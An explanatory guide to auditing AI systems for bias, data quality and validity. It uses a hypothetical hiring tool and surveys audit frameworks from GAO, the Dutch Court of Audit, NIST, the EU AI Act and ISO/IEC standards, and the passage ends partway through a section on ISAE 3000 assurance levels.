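# Auditing AI systems for bias, data quality and valid results

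## What an AI audit examines

An AI audit is a systematic, written comparison of an AI system with stated criteria, made by someone who is free to report what they find. The criteria are requirements the system must meet, such as a law, a technical standard, a company policy or a promise in a sales contract. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) includes the same elements in its definition of an audit, in which an auditor works independently, gathers objective evidence and determines how far the organisation meets the criteria.

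AI auditing draws on two traditions. One is financial auditing, in which accountants check a company's books, and this is what most people associate with the word "audit". The other is the "audit study", which government economists first used to look for racial discrimination in housing, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). An AI audit can therefore be a compliance review of a company's paperwork or an experiment that tests one website for bias.

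An AI system includes a model, the software that turns inputs into predictions, and the data feeds, rules and people that turn those predictions into decisions. Many checks cover only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. The paper found 58 publications on audits that look at how the parts of a system work together, and nearly two-thirds of those propose a method without applying an existing one.

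### From old applications to a decision

A hypothetical call-centre company receives about 2,500 job applications a year. Its recruiters used to read every one, but the company now uses a hiring tool it bought from a software vendor. This makes the company the tool's deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The company gave the vendor its records of 10,000 past applications. Each record contains the applicant's CV, their answers to a questionnaire, and whether the recruiters hired them. The hiring decision is the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict.

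The model finds patterns in the CVs and answers that were associated with "hired", and gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score at or above the company's threshold of 60 go on a shortlist, and a recruiter interviews them and decides whom to hire. Company policy requires a recruiter to read every application that scores below 60 before the software sends a rejection.

Records can be incomplete or wrong. For example, one office may have kept only the files of people it hired, or a clerk may have entered applicants who declined an offer as "not hired". Even accurate records can be a poor guide to people unlike those they describe. If all 10,000 applicants wanted office jobs, their files may not be much help in assessing applicants who want to work from home.

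The label has a different problem, because "hired" records what the recruiters did. Suppose that for years they turned down people with gaps in their employment, and that more women than men had such gaps. The model will learn that preference, and deleting the column for sex will not remove it, because the CV still shows the gap. "Hired" also does not mean "good at the job", which is what the company wants to know. A score has construct validity if it measures what its seller claims it measures. The company could use supervisors' ratings as the label instead, but it has ratings only for the people it hired, and supervisors have their own preferences.

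Auditors use the term leakage for training a model on information that won't be available when it is used. For example, old hiring records may include the date of the reference check, which recruiters entered only after choosing a candidate. A model with access to that field will do very well on old records but badly on new applications, where the field is always blank.

An audit also examines the threshold and how recruiters use the score. The company chooses the threshold, and moving it changes who gets turned away, possibly more in one group than in another. A recruiter who trusts the score may stop reading applications closely, while one who distrusts it may overrule it mainly for applicants from a familiar background. Either habit can lead to poor decisions even when the model is sound, and testing the model alone will not detect this.

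### Training, validation and test data

The vendor divides the 10,000 records into three sets. The model learns patterns from 8,000 of them, the training data. The vendor uses another 1,000, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and try out settings such as the threshold. The vendor sets aside the last 1,000, the test data, until the model is final, then runs the model on them once to estimate how it will perform on new applicants.

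The separation matters because a flexible model can fit its training records almost perfectly, accidents included, so a good result there proves little. The validation result is flattering too, though less so, since the vendor kept whichever version did best on those records. Test data go the same way if the vendor looks at them after every change. An auditor therefore asks how many times the vendor ran the test, and whether anyone who applied twice has one application in the training data and the other in the test data. (The name "validation data" misleads many newcomers. It has nothing to do with whether the tool is valid.)

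### Reading one test result

A confusion matrix is a table that sets a model's predictions against the recorded answers. For the hiring tool, with the threshold at 60, the test data give this one:

| | Recruiters hired | Recruiters turned down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shortlists | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Tool does not shortlist | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
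| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from it, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- Accuracy is the share of all applicants on whom the tool and the recruiters agree: (150 + 700) ÷ 1,000, or 85%.
- The false positive rate is the share of turned-down applicants whom the tool shortlists: 100 ÷ 800, or 12.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of hired applicants whom the tool misses: 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.
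- Precision is the share of the shortlist whom the recruiters had hired: 150 ÷ 250, or 60%.

Vendors like to quote accuracy, but it is the easiest figure to misread. A tool that rejected everybody would be 80% accurate here, because the recruiters turned down 800 of the 1,000. If the company raises the threshold to 75, the shortlist shrinks to 120 people, of whom the recruiters had hired 100. Accuracy rises to 88% and precision to 83%, and the false positive rate falls to 2.5%. But the false negative rate doubles to 50%, so the tool now misses half the people the recruiters wanted. The matrix doesn't show which threshold is better, because that depends on whether the company minds more about wasted interviews or lost candidates.

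A "false positive" in this table is someone the tool shortlisted but the recruiters turned down, who might have been excellent at the job. If a recruiter wrongly rejected a woman with a career gap and the tool shortlists her, the table counts this as the tool's mistake.

### Three questions that need separate answers

An auditor of the hiring tool needs to find out whether the data are fit for the purpose, whether the tool disadvantages some groups, and whether its results mean what the company takes them to mean. A good result on one of these questions is not evidence of a good result on the others.

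An audit that measured only group differences would pass a tool that ignores the applications and shortlists a quarter of applicants by lottery. Over many applicants, the tool selects men and women at nearly the same rate, so its impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often) is close to 1, which means equal rates. But its selections don't predict whom the recruiters hired. From the same 1,000 test applicants, it would shortlist, on average, 50 of the 200 people hired and 200 of the 800 turned down. Its precision is therefore 20%, the same as the share the recruiters hired overall.

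The opposite case is more common and harder to spot. If the recruiters consistently marked down candidates for career gaps, a model that does the same will often agree with them and achieve excellent rates on the test data. The test data carry the same label as the training data, so comparing the model's results with that label does not reveal the bias. Clean data do not help either, because unfair decisions can be recorded accurately.

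### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People use several related terms as if they meant "audit". The confusion matrix above comes from a model evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both, and it ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing, which generates evidence about what a model does, from audit and certification, which check a claim that somebody is already making. So the vendor's evaluation produces the 25% figure for missed candidates, and the auditor asks how the vendor got that figure, whether the test applicants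 resemble the real ones, and whether 25% is within the contract's limit.

An impact assessment looks at whom a system might harm and how. The call-centre company might do one before buying the tool and conclude that applicants with disabilities need another way to apply. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), proposals for such assessments mostly have the organisation do the work internally, whereas an effective external audit has to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. Usage varies, though, and Hartmann and colleagues count risk assessments as one type of audit.

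A certification body issues a certificate when an audit has gone well, and the certificate's value depends on the criteria the audit used. If the vendor holds a certificate for its management system, meaning the policies and processes it uses to run its work, that is some evidence of orderly record-keeping but very little evidence that the hiring tool predicts anything. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to check. They also warn that an audit conclusion about a frequently updated AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

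"Assurance" has the least settled meaning of these words. In its narrow sense, it is a conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, about whether the evidence supports a claim. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues use it more broadly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, while assurance also examines how people built and run the system, and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing. Someone commissioning either should ask whether the work covers the process as well as the outputs, because some of the worst faults are in the process.

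### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in their relation to the organisation they audit. In ISO's scheme, a first-party audit is internal, meaning that the vendor checks its own tool or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, does the checking, as when the call-centre company inspects the vendor before signing. Regulators or independent auditing organisations, such as certification bodies, conduct third-party audits.

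Writers on AI often disagree about what counts as a third-party audit. Hartmann and colleagues call it a second-party audit when a contractor, such as a consulting firm, audits the developer that hired it. They reserve "third party" for those with no contractual relationship to the developer, such as journalists and campaign groups. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. A consulting firm paid by the developer could therefore be called a first, second or third party, depending on the writer. The strictest usage, and the safest for readers of audit reports, limits "third-party audit" to audits by a body independent of both the developer and the deployer.

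Sources also disagree about whether outsiders who work without permission are conducting audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the news organisation ProPublica's work on COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, as an audit. That work found racial bias against defendants of colour. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits journalists and academics with a critical role in exposing weak systems, but notes that by convention such work does not count as an audit. The disagreement is partly about access. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model or its training data.

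Insiders, by contrast, can see everything but have a stake in the result, and Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Even so, rules tend to provide for self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* analyses 136 provisions, of which ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count in both groups because they offer a choice.

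### The four parts of a finding

Auditors report what they learn as findings, which usually follow a four-part structure from government auditing. GAO's *Requirements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, sets out the four parts. The criterion is the required or desired state, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the difference between the two, and the effect is what results from that difference.

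In the hiring example, the criterion could be the company's own policy that a recruiter reads every application scoring below 60 before a rejection goes out. It could also come from a law or a published framework, such as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The auditor examines three months of the software's logs, which cover 600 applicants, 450 of whom scored below 60. The condition is that recruiters opened 45 of those 450 applications in time, and the other 405 people were rejected before anyone opened their applications. The cause is a default setting that sends rejections at midnight on the day of application, which nobody at the company had changed.

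The auditor can estimate the effect from the confusion matrix. In the test data, the recruiters had hired 50 of the 750 applicants below the threshold, or one in fifteen. If the new applicants resemble those in the test data, the software turned away about 27 people whom the recruiters would have wanted. The finding should present this figure as an estimate.

Not every finding needs all four parts. According to GAO, the condition is enough when an audit covers only the current state of a programme. Findings can also be favourable, and the European Court of Auditors tells its staff to report good practice as well as deficiencies. A shortfall usually leads to a recommendation, which *Audit Findings*, a Graduate School USA lesson for government auditors, lists as a further element.

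The cause of a problem deserves the most care because the recommendation depends on it. For example, an auditor who found 405 unread applications and blamed careless recruiters would recommend a training course, which would not stop the software from sending rejections at midnight.

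## Government frameworks an audit can use

Auditors of AI systems often take the criterion in a finding from a framework that a government body has published. A few of these frameworks are law. The rest are guidance, so an organisation that falls short of one has broken no rule unless a contract or its own policy commits it to that framework. In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) reviewed the existing approaches and found no standard audit requirements for AI in the public sector.

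### GAO's four principles

GAO published its framework in June 2021 for US federal agencies and for anyone else who builds, buys or uses AI. It has four principles. Governance covers an organisation's goals, responsibilities and compliance with the law. Data covers the origin, reliability and representativeness of what goes into the system. Performance covers whether the results serve the programme's objectives, and monitoring covers whether they continue to do so. The framework divides these principles into 31 practices: nine each for governance and performance, eight for data and five for monitoring. GAO included a practice only if at least two independent sources had described it as important.

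Every practice consists of a one-sentence statement, some questions to consider and a set of audit procedures. In the practice on roles and responsibilities, for example, the questions cover who has authority over the system and whether those people know they have it. Under the procedures, the auditor collects organisation charts and board charters, checks whether the structure allows timely corrections, and interviews managers. At the call-centre company, an auditor following these steps would soon ask who controls the setting that sends rejections at midnight.

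The data practices separate the data developers use to build a model from the data the running system takes in. The framework covers bias under both data and performance, and validity mostly under performance. For performance, GAO asks the organisation to test each component against defined metrics, then test the whole system across a wide range of conditions, and document both rounds of testing well enough for an outsider to reproduce the results. The hiring model could pass the component tests while the software around it failed the system tests.

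The framework sets no passing score. Each organisation defines its own performance metrics and decides how much drift (change over time in the data or in the relationship being predicted) it will accept. At a forum GAO held while drafting the framework, one expert advised judging data against the organisation's own definition of bias. An agency with undemanding definitions could therefore satisfy many of the practices. An auditor who needs a yes-or-no answer has to take a limit from another source, such as the vendor's contract, or assess whether the organisation's own limits are defensible.

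The framework is voluntary, but agencies can expect GAO to use it when auditing them, as it did with the Department of Homeland Security.

### The five-country audit catalogue

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint paper on auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof describes it as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind for public administration. The joint paper's core is an audit catalogue that sets out topics by risk and suggests tests for each. A spreadsheet tool turns the catalogue into a questionnaire for a particular audit. AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* describes the intended reader as an auditor with some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning.

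The catalogue covers the model in more detail than GAO's framework does. Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarises it for the Norwegian office. The auditor checks whether developers used the same records to build and verify the model, and whether they used more personal data than they needed. To assess fairness, the auditor looks at how the model treats different groups, because a carelessly built model can amplify a slight bias in its data. A skilled auditor can also reproduce the development work from the documentation and train other models for comparison. If a simple model does as well as an opaque one, the agency will struggle to justify the opaque one.

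The evidence for all this is well-commented code, records of the hardware and software used, and a plan for maintaining the model.

The offices place different emphasis on auditors' technical skills. Beckstrom says that highly specialised knowledge isn't always necessary, because much of the work resembles any project audit, such as checking whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. The UK NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, by Daniel Lambauer, is more demanding. It calls for auditors to understand common coding languages, how developers implement models, and the basics of cloud services. A team without those skills can still audit a system's governance, but it will have to take the performance figures largely on trust.

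Lambauer also describes how these systems go wrong. Developers focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who own the system may never tell the developers what they need. Agencies that buy a model from outside may not know how to maintain it or keep it lawful. These problems are not unique to government, and the call-centre company is exposed to the last one too.

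The catalogue is guidance for auditors and imposes no duties on the agencies they audit.

### The Dutch framework and its nine algorithms

The framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) has five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. IT general controls are the ordinary safeguards around any computer system, such as access rights, change logs and back-ups. The framework also covers simple rule-based software, so it is useful for systems that a machine-learning checklist would not cover.

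Each entry pairs a risk with a question. The Netherlands Court of Audit has auditors ask whether the data represent the population on which the algorithm is used, and whether developers kept training, validation and test data separate. To check for bias, auditors look for unwanted differences in the data and for others that the developers' modelling choices introduced. The validity questions include whether the model's inputs contain the outcome it is supposed to predict, a problem known as leakage, and whether the model reflects current law. For example, a benefits model built on last year's income limits will give wrong answers once those limits change.

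*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the court's staff, explains how the court gets from these questions to an opinion. Auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk, which is high if the control is ineffective, although they may lower that rating if the context or another safeguard justifies it. Finally, they decide whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework and, if not, whether to record a shortcoming against the minister.

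The court chose the nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) from those in current use, based on their effect on citizens and businesses, their risk and their field. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
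| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with the outside supplier on who was responsible for what |
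| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | No such agreement either; could not verify the results independently; had not assessed the effect on data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get COVID-19 support | Inadequate IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
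| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |

Most of these failures have little to do with statistics. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Even the bias findings concern missing checks. The court reported that the police had not checked their system for bias, not that the system was biased. In the case of the passport photographs, it warned that the agency's inability to check the software's judgements could lead to discrimination. A missing safeguard does not show that harm occurred, and an algorithm that "met all requirements" can still make wrong decisions.

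The court recommended written agreements with suppliers, effective IT controls, and regular checks for bias during design and use. In a news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), it said the State Secretary for Digitisation had taken immediate action but called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also found that switching an algorithm off has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal budget applications, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

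The court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that problems in governance tend to reappear in the other parts of the framework. An organisation that doesn't monitor performance, for example, usually can't show that it has reduced the model's risks. One organisation was trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments with a small team. The auditors see a clear improvement in how the government uses AI, but they are judging their own influence. Brand and colleagues, who reviewed version 2.0 of the framework (2024), find it very detailed but would separate bias from the rest of "model and data". They also note that it does not cover human rights in general.

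*Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, by Norway's audit office (Riksrevisjonen), combines the Dutch framework with the five-country catalogue. It comes from the office's audit of AI in central government, which examined four systems. Auditors rate the answer to each question low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and convert the total for each ethical principle into a percentage, which the office modestly calls an "activity level". The percentages need careful interpretation, because a system can score well on a principle despite a low rating on an important question. Equal treatment, for example, has six questions, one of which is whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A purchased system rated low on that question and high on the other five would score 83%.

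### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), a US government notice, describes it as a voluntary process for managing AI risks. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation sets its policies, works out where and on whom it will use a system, measures the risks, and acts on the results.

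NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety and fairness. Under the "measure" function, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply outside the conditions in which it was developed. It also evaluates fairness and bias and records the findings. NIST distinguishes bias in institutions and society, in data and computation, and in human thinking, so an audit that uses the framework should cover the recruiters as well as the model.

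An organisation usually applies the NIST framework itself, and NIST lets it decide how much risk to tolerate. Brand and colleagues' suggestion that the framework could be described as a form of audit is therefore generous. An auditor can use the framework as criteria when someone has promised to follow it, for example a vendor in a sales contract. The auditor can then ask for the documented results and check them.

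### Rules for US federal agencies

Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, defined as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and monitor performance and adverse effects. It must also train the system's operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

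The impact assessment is the main document for an auditor to request. It covers the system's purpose, the quality and suitability of the data, the likely effects on the public, and the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not develop the system. Because the reviewer works for the agency, this is a first-party check. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place. The memorandum requires them to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

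The 2025 memorandum is less specific about bias than the 2024 version it replaced. The 2024 version required agencies to look for significant differences in a system's performance across demographic groups and to mitigate discrimination. The 2025 version keeps civil rights among the effects to assess but drops that separate requirement.

### The US position on disparate impact

Disparate impact occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face does more harm to one protected group than to others, whether or not anyone intended it. Most bias audits measure this kind of difference. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the relevant federal law for employment. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines how such cases have worked. The worker shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can reply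 that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since 2025. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone. The office reads the law as prohibiting only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, require proof that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and require that any alternative serve the employer equally well.

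The Transportation Department announced the following day that it was also rescinding its disparate-impact rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

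These steps change what federal agencies enforce, but they do not repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can still sue, and state and local rules still apply, including New York City's Local Law 144 on bias audits of hiring tools. An audit of the hiring tool should therefore still compare men's and women's selection rates, and its report should name the law it used and the date. The auditor should also record which part of the process produces any gap and whether another threshold would narrow it without lowering the quality of the shortlist, because the two sides would argue about these facts under either reading of the law.

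### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people. This questionnaire covers the project, its data, the decisions involved and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. Level I covers projects that score up to 25% of the maximum, and Level IV covers those above 75%.

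At every level, the department must test for unintended bias before launch, check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and monitor the results. It must also publish the completed assessment so that outsiders can check it. From Level II upwards, it must arrange a peer review by qualified experts, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

The weak point is that departments score themselves. One set of questions covers safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points on these gets a 15% cut in its impact score. With that cut, a project that scored 54% would drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. An auditor should verify each answer, starting with the ones that earned the reduction.

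### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds private companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The hiring tool falls under employment. If the call-centre company operated in the EU, its vendor would be the "provider", which has most of the duties, and the company would be the "deployer". Providers that breach the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

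Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from and how they prepared and labelled them, state what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for bias that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The requirement to state what the data are supposed to measure is useful to an auditor because it obliges the vendor of a hiring system, for example, to say in writing whether the label "hired" stands for suitability for the job or only for recruiters' past choices.

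Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy level, so the auditor checks whether the provider's figure is true and adequate for the system's purpose. Evidence includes the technical documentation, test reports and logs that the Act requires providers to keep. Deployers' duties include human oversight and, where they control the input data, making sure those data are relevant and representative.

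Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets these requirements. Article 43 lets providers do this themselves for every stand-alone field on the list except biometrics, so the hiring tool's vendor can assess its own product. Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant EU-recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must carry out the assessment. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices involves a notified body. A provider may also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but this exemption excludes systems that profile people, as the hiring tool does.

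None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are in force and also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Some other parts of the Act have earlier dates, including a set of new prohibitions that start on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

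Until the high-risk rules take effect, an auditor can use them to see what a vendor will have to show, but failing to meet them is not yet a breach. Data protection law is already binding, and *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, offers a way to audit against it. The checklist divides a system's life into training, operation and the decisions that follow, and notes that different organisations may be legally responsible for the personal data at each stage. For the hiring tool, the vendor may be responsible for the training and the call-centre company for the rejections, so an auditor needs records from both.

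## Industry standards and how they compare with government frameworks

Vendors often try to reassure customers with a certificate or an accountant's report. These documents rest on standards from private bodies, mainly ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly, and the professional associations of accountants and internal auditors. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They also differ in scope, so one vendor's certificate may cover its office procedures while another's report covers a single number.

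### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which IEC (2023) presents as a structured way for organisations that provide or use AI to manage the risks and opportunities. The organisation has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, including some on data quality, data provenance (where data came from and what was done to them) and system testing. The organisation selects the controls it needs and has to justify leaving any out.

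The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum difference between groups. The organisation decides how much risk to accept, and the certification body checks that the organisation has a sound procedure for deciding and follows it.

Certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems. They audit in two stages, first reviewing documents and then checking what staff do in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. Auditors examine only a sample of records, so they may never open the file on a particular product. An organization must correct any major failing before it receives the certificate, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is enough.

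ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to the general standard that makes sure certifiers have specialised knowledge. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence and the suspension of certificates. It also devotes 14 of its 31 pages to calculating how long an audit should take, which makes sense because certifiers compete for clients and a short audit is cheaper. IEC (2025) classes this certification as a third-party activity, although the vendor chooses and pays the certifier.

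A customer should read the scope printed on the certificate, which lists the activities and sites covered, because a large vendor may have certified only one division. Certificates for AI products, as opposed to management systems, fall under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO and IEC were still writing guidance for AI product certification schemes in July 2026.

### Standards for data and bias

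The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Its first part sets out the vocabulary, the second defines measures, and later parts cover requirements, processes and governance. The measures include completeness, accuracy, balance and representativeness (how closely a dataset matches the population on which the system is used). For example, if 9,200 of the call-centre company's 10,000 old applications have an answer to every question, an auditor could report that 92% of the records are complete. Under the series, the organisation decides whether 92% is enough.

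Two other ISO/IEC documents cover bias. Technical report 24027, from 2021, describes where bias comes from and how to measure it, for example by comparing selection rates or error rates between groups. Technical specification 12791, from 2024, describes ways to reduce bias during development. Neither sets a limit on how much bias is acceptable, and the measures in the technical report can give conflicting results for the same model.

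Auditors have fewer standards to draw on for validity. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists standards on measuring the performance of classification models and on testing AI as still in development in July 2026. Even if finished, these standards would mainly help auditors calculate the hiring tool's error rates, and could not establish whether "hired" is a good stand-in for "good at the job".

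### European standards for the AI Act

The EU AI Act states its requirements in broad terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and relies on technical standards for the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these at the European Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

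Only one standard has reached that point. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and its reference in the Official Journal took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Luxembourg data sheet lists the standards on data and bias as still in development.

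| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
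| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

Following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that a vendor's training data satisfy Article 10 or that its system's accuracy satisfies Article 15. The standard's October 2025 draft let providers choose to meet each of those requirements with another standard or with their own technical solution. If a vendor has devised its own bias test, the auditor has to judge whether that test is sound.

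The same draft defines "quality" as compliance with the Act and leaves out the customer expectations that ordinary quality standards include. A vendor could meet this definition even if the call-centre company is unhappy with the people it hires. The draft's definition of validation is more useful. Verification means confirming with evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means also confirming that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The hiring tool's vendor can verify that the tool agrees with recruiters 85% of the time. To validate the tool, the vendor would have to show that agreeing with recruiters is an adequate way to choose staff.

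The standards are late, according to the preamble of the law that postponed the high-risk rules, published on EUR-Lex. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. A draft that gets a positive response in the public enquiry now skips the formal vote, and comments are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus. On November 27, 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Since revisions may follow soon after publication, an audit report should name the edition it used.

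CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a vendor complies with the Act.

### Accountants' assurance reports

Accountants use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, to examine something other than a company's historical financial statements. It applies to almost any subject, including AI. Each examination involves an organisation responsible for the subject, an independent practitioner, and the people who will rely on the report. The practitioner may accept the work only if the criteria for judging the subject are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers.

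ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. Suppose the vendor states that, from January to June, the tool shortlisted women at no less than 80% of the rate for men.

For **limited assurance**, the practitioner might interview the vendor's analysts, read through the calculation and ask about any month that looks odd. The practitioner then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The amount of work behind this conclusion varies a lot, so readers can check the summary of procedures that the report must include.

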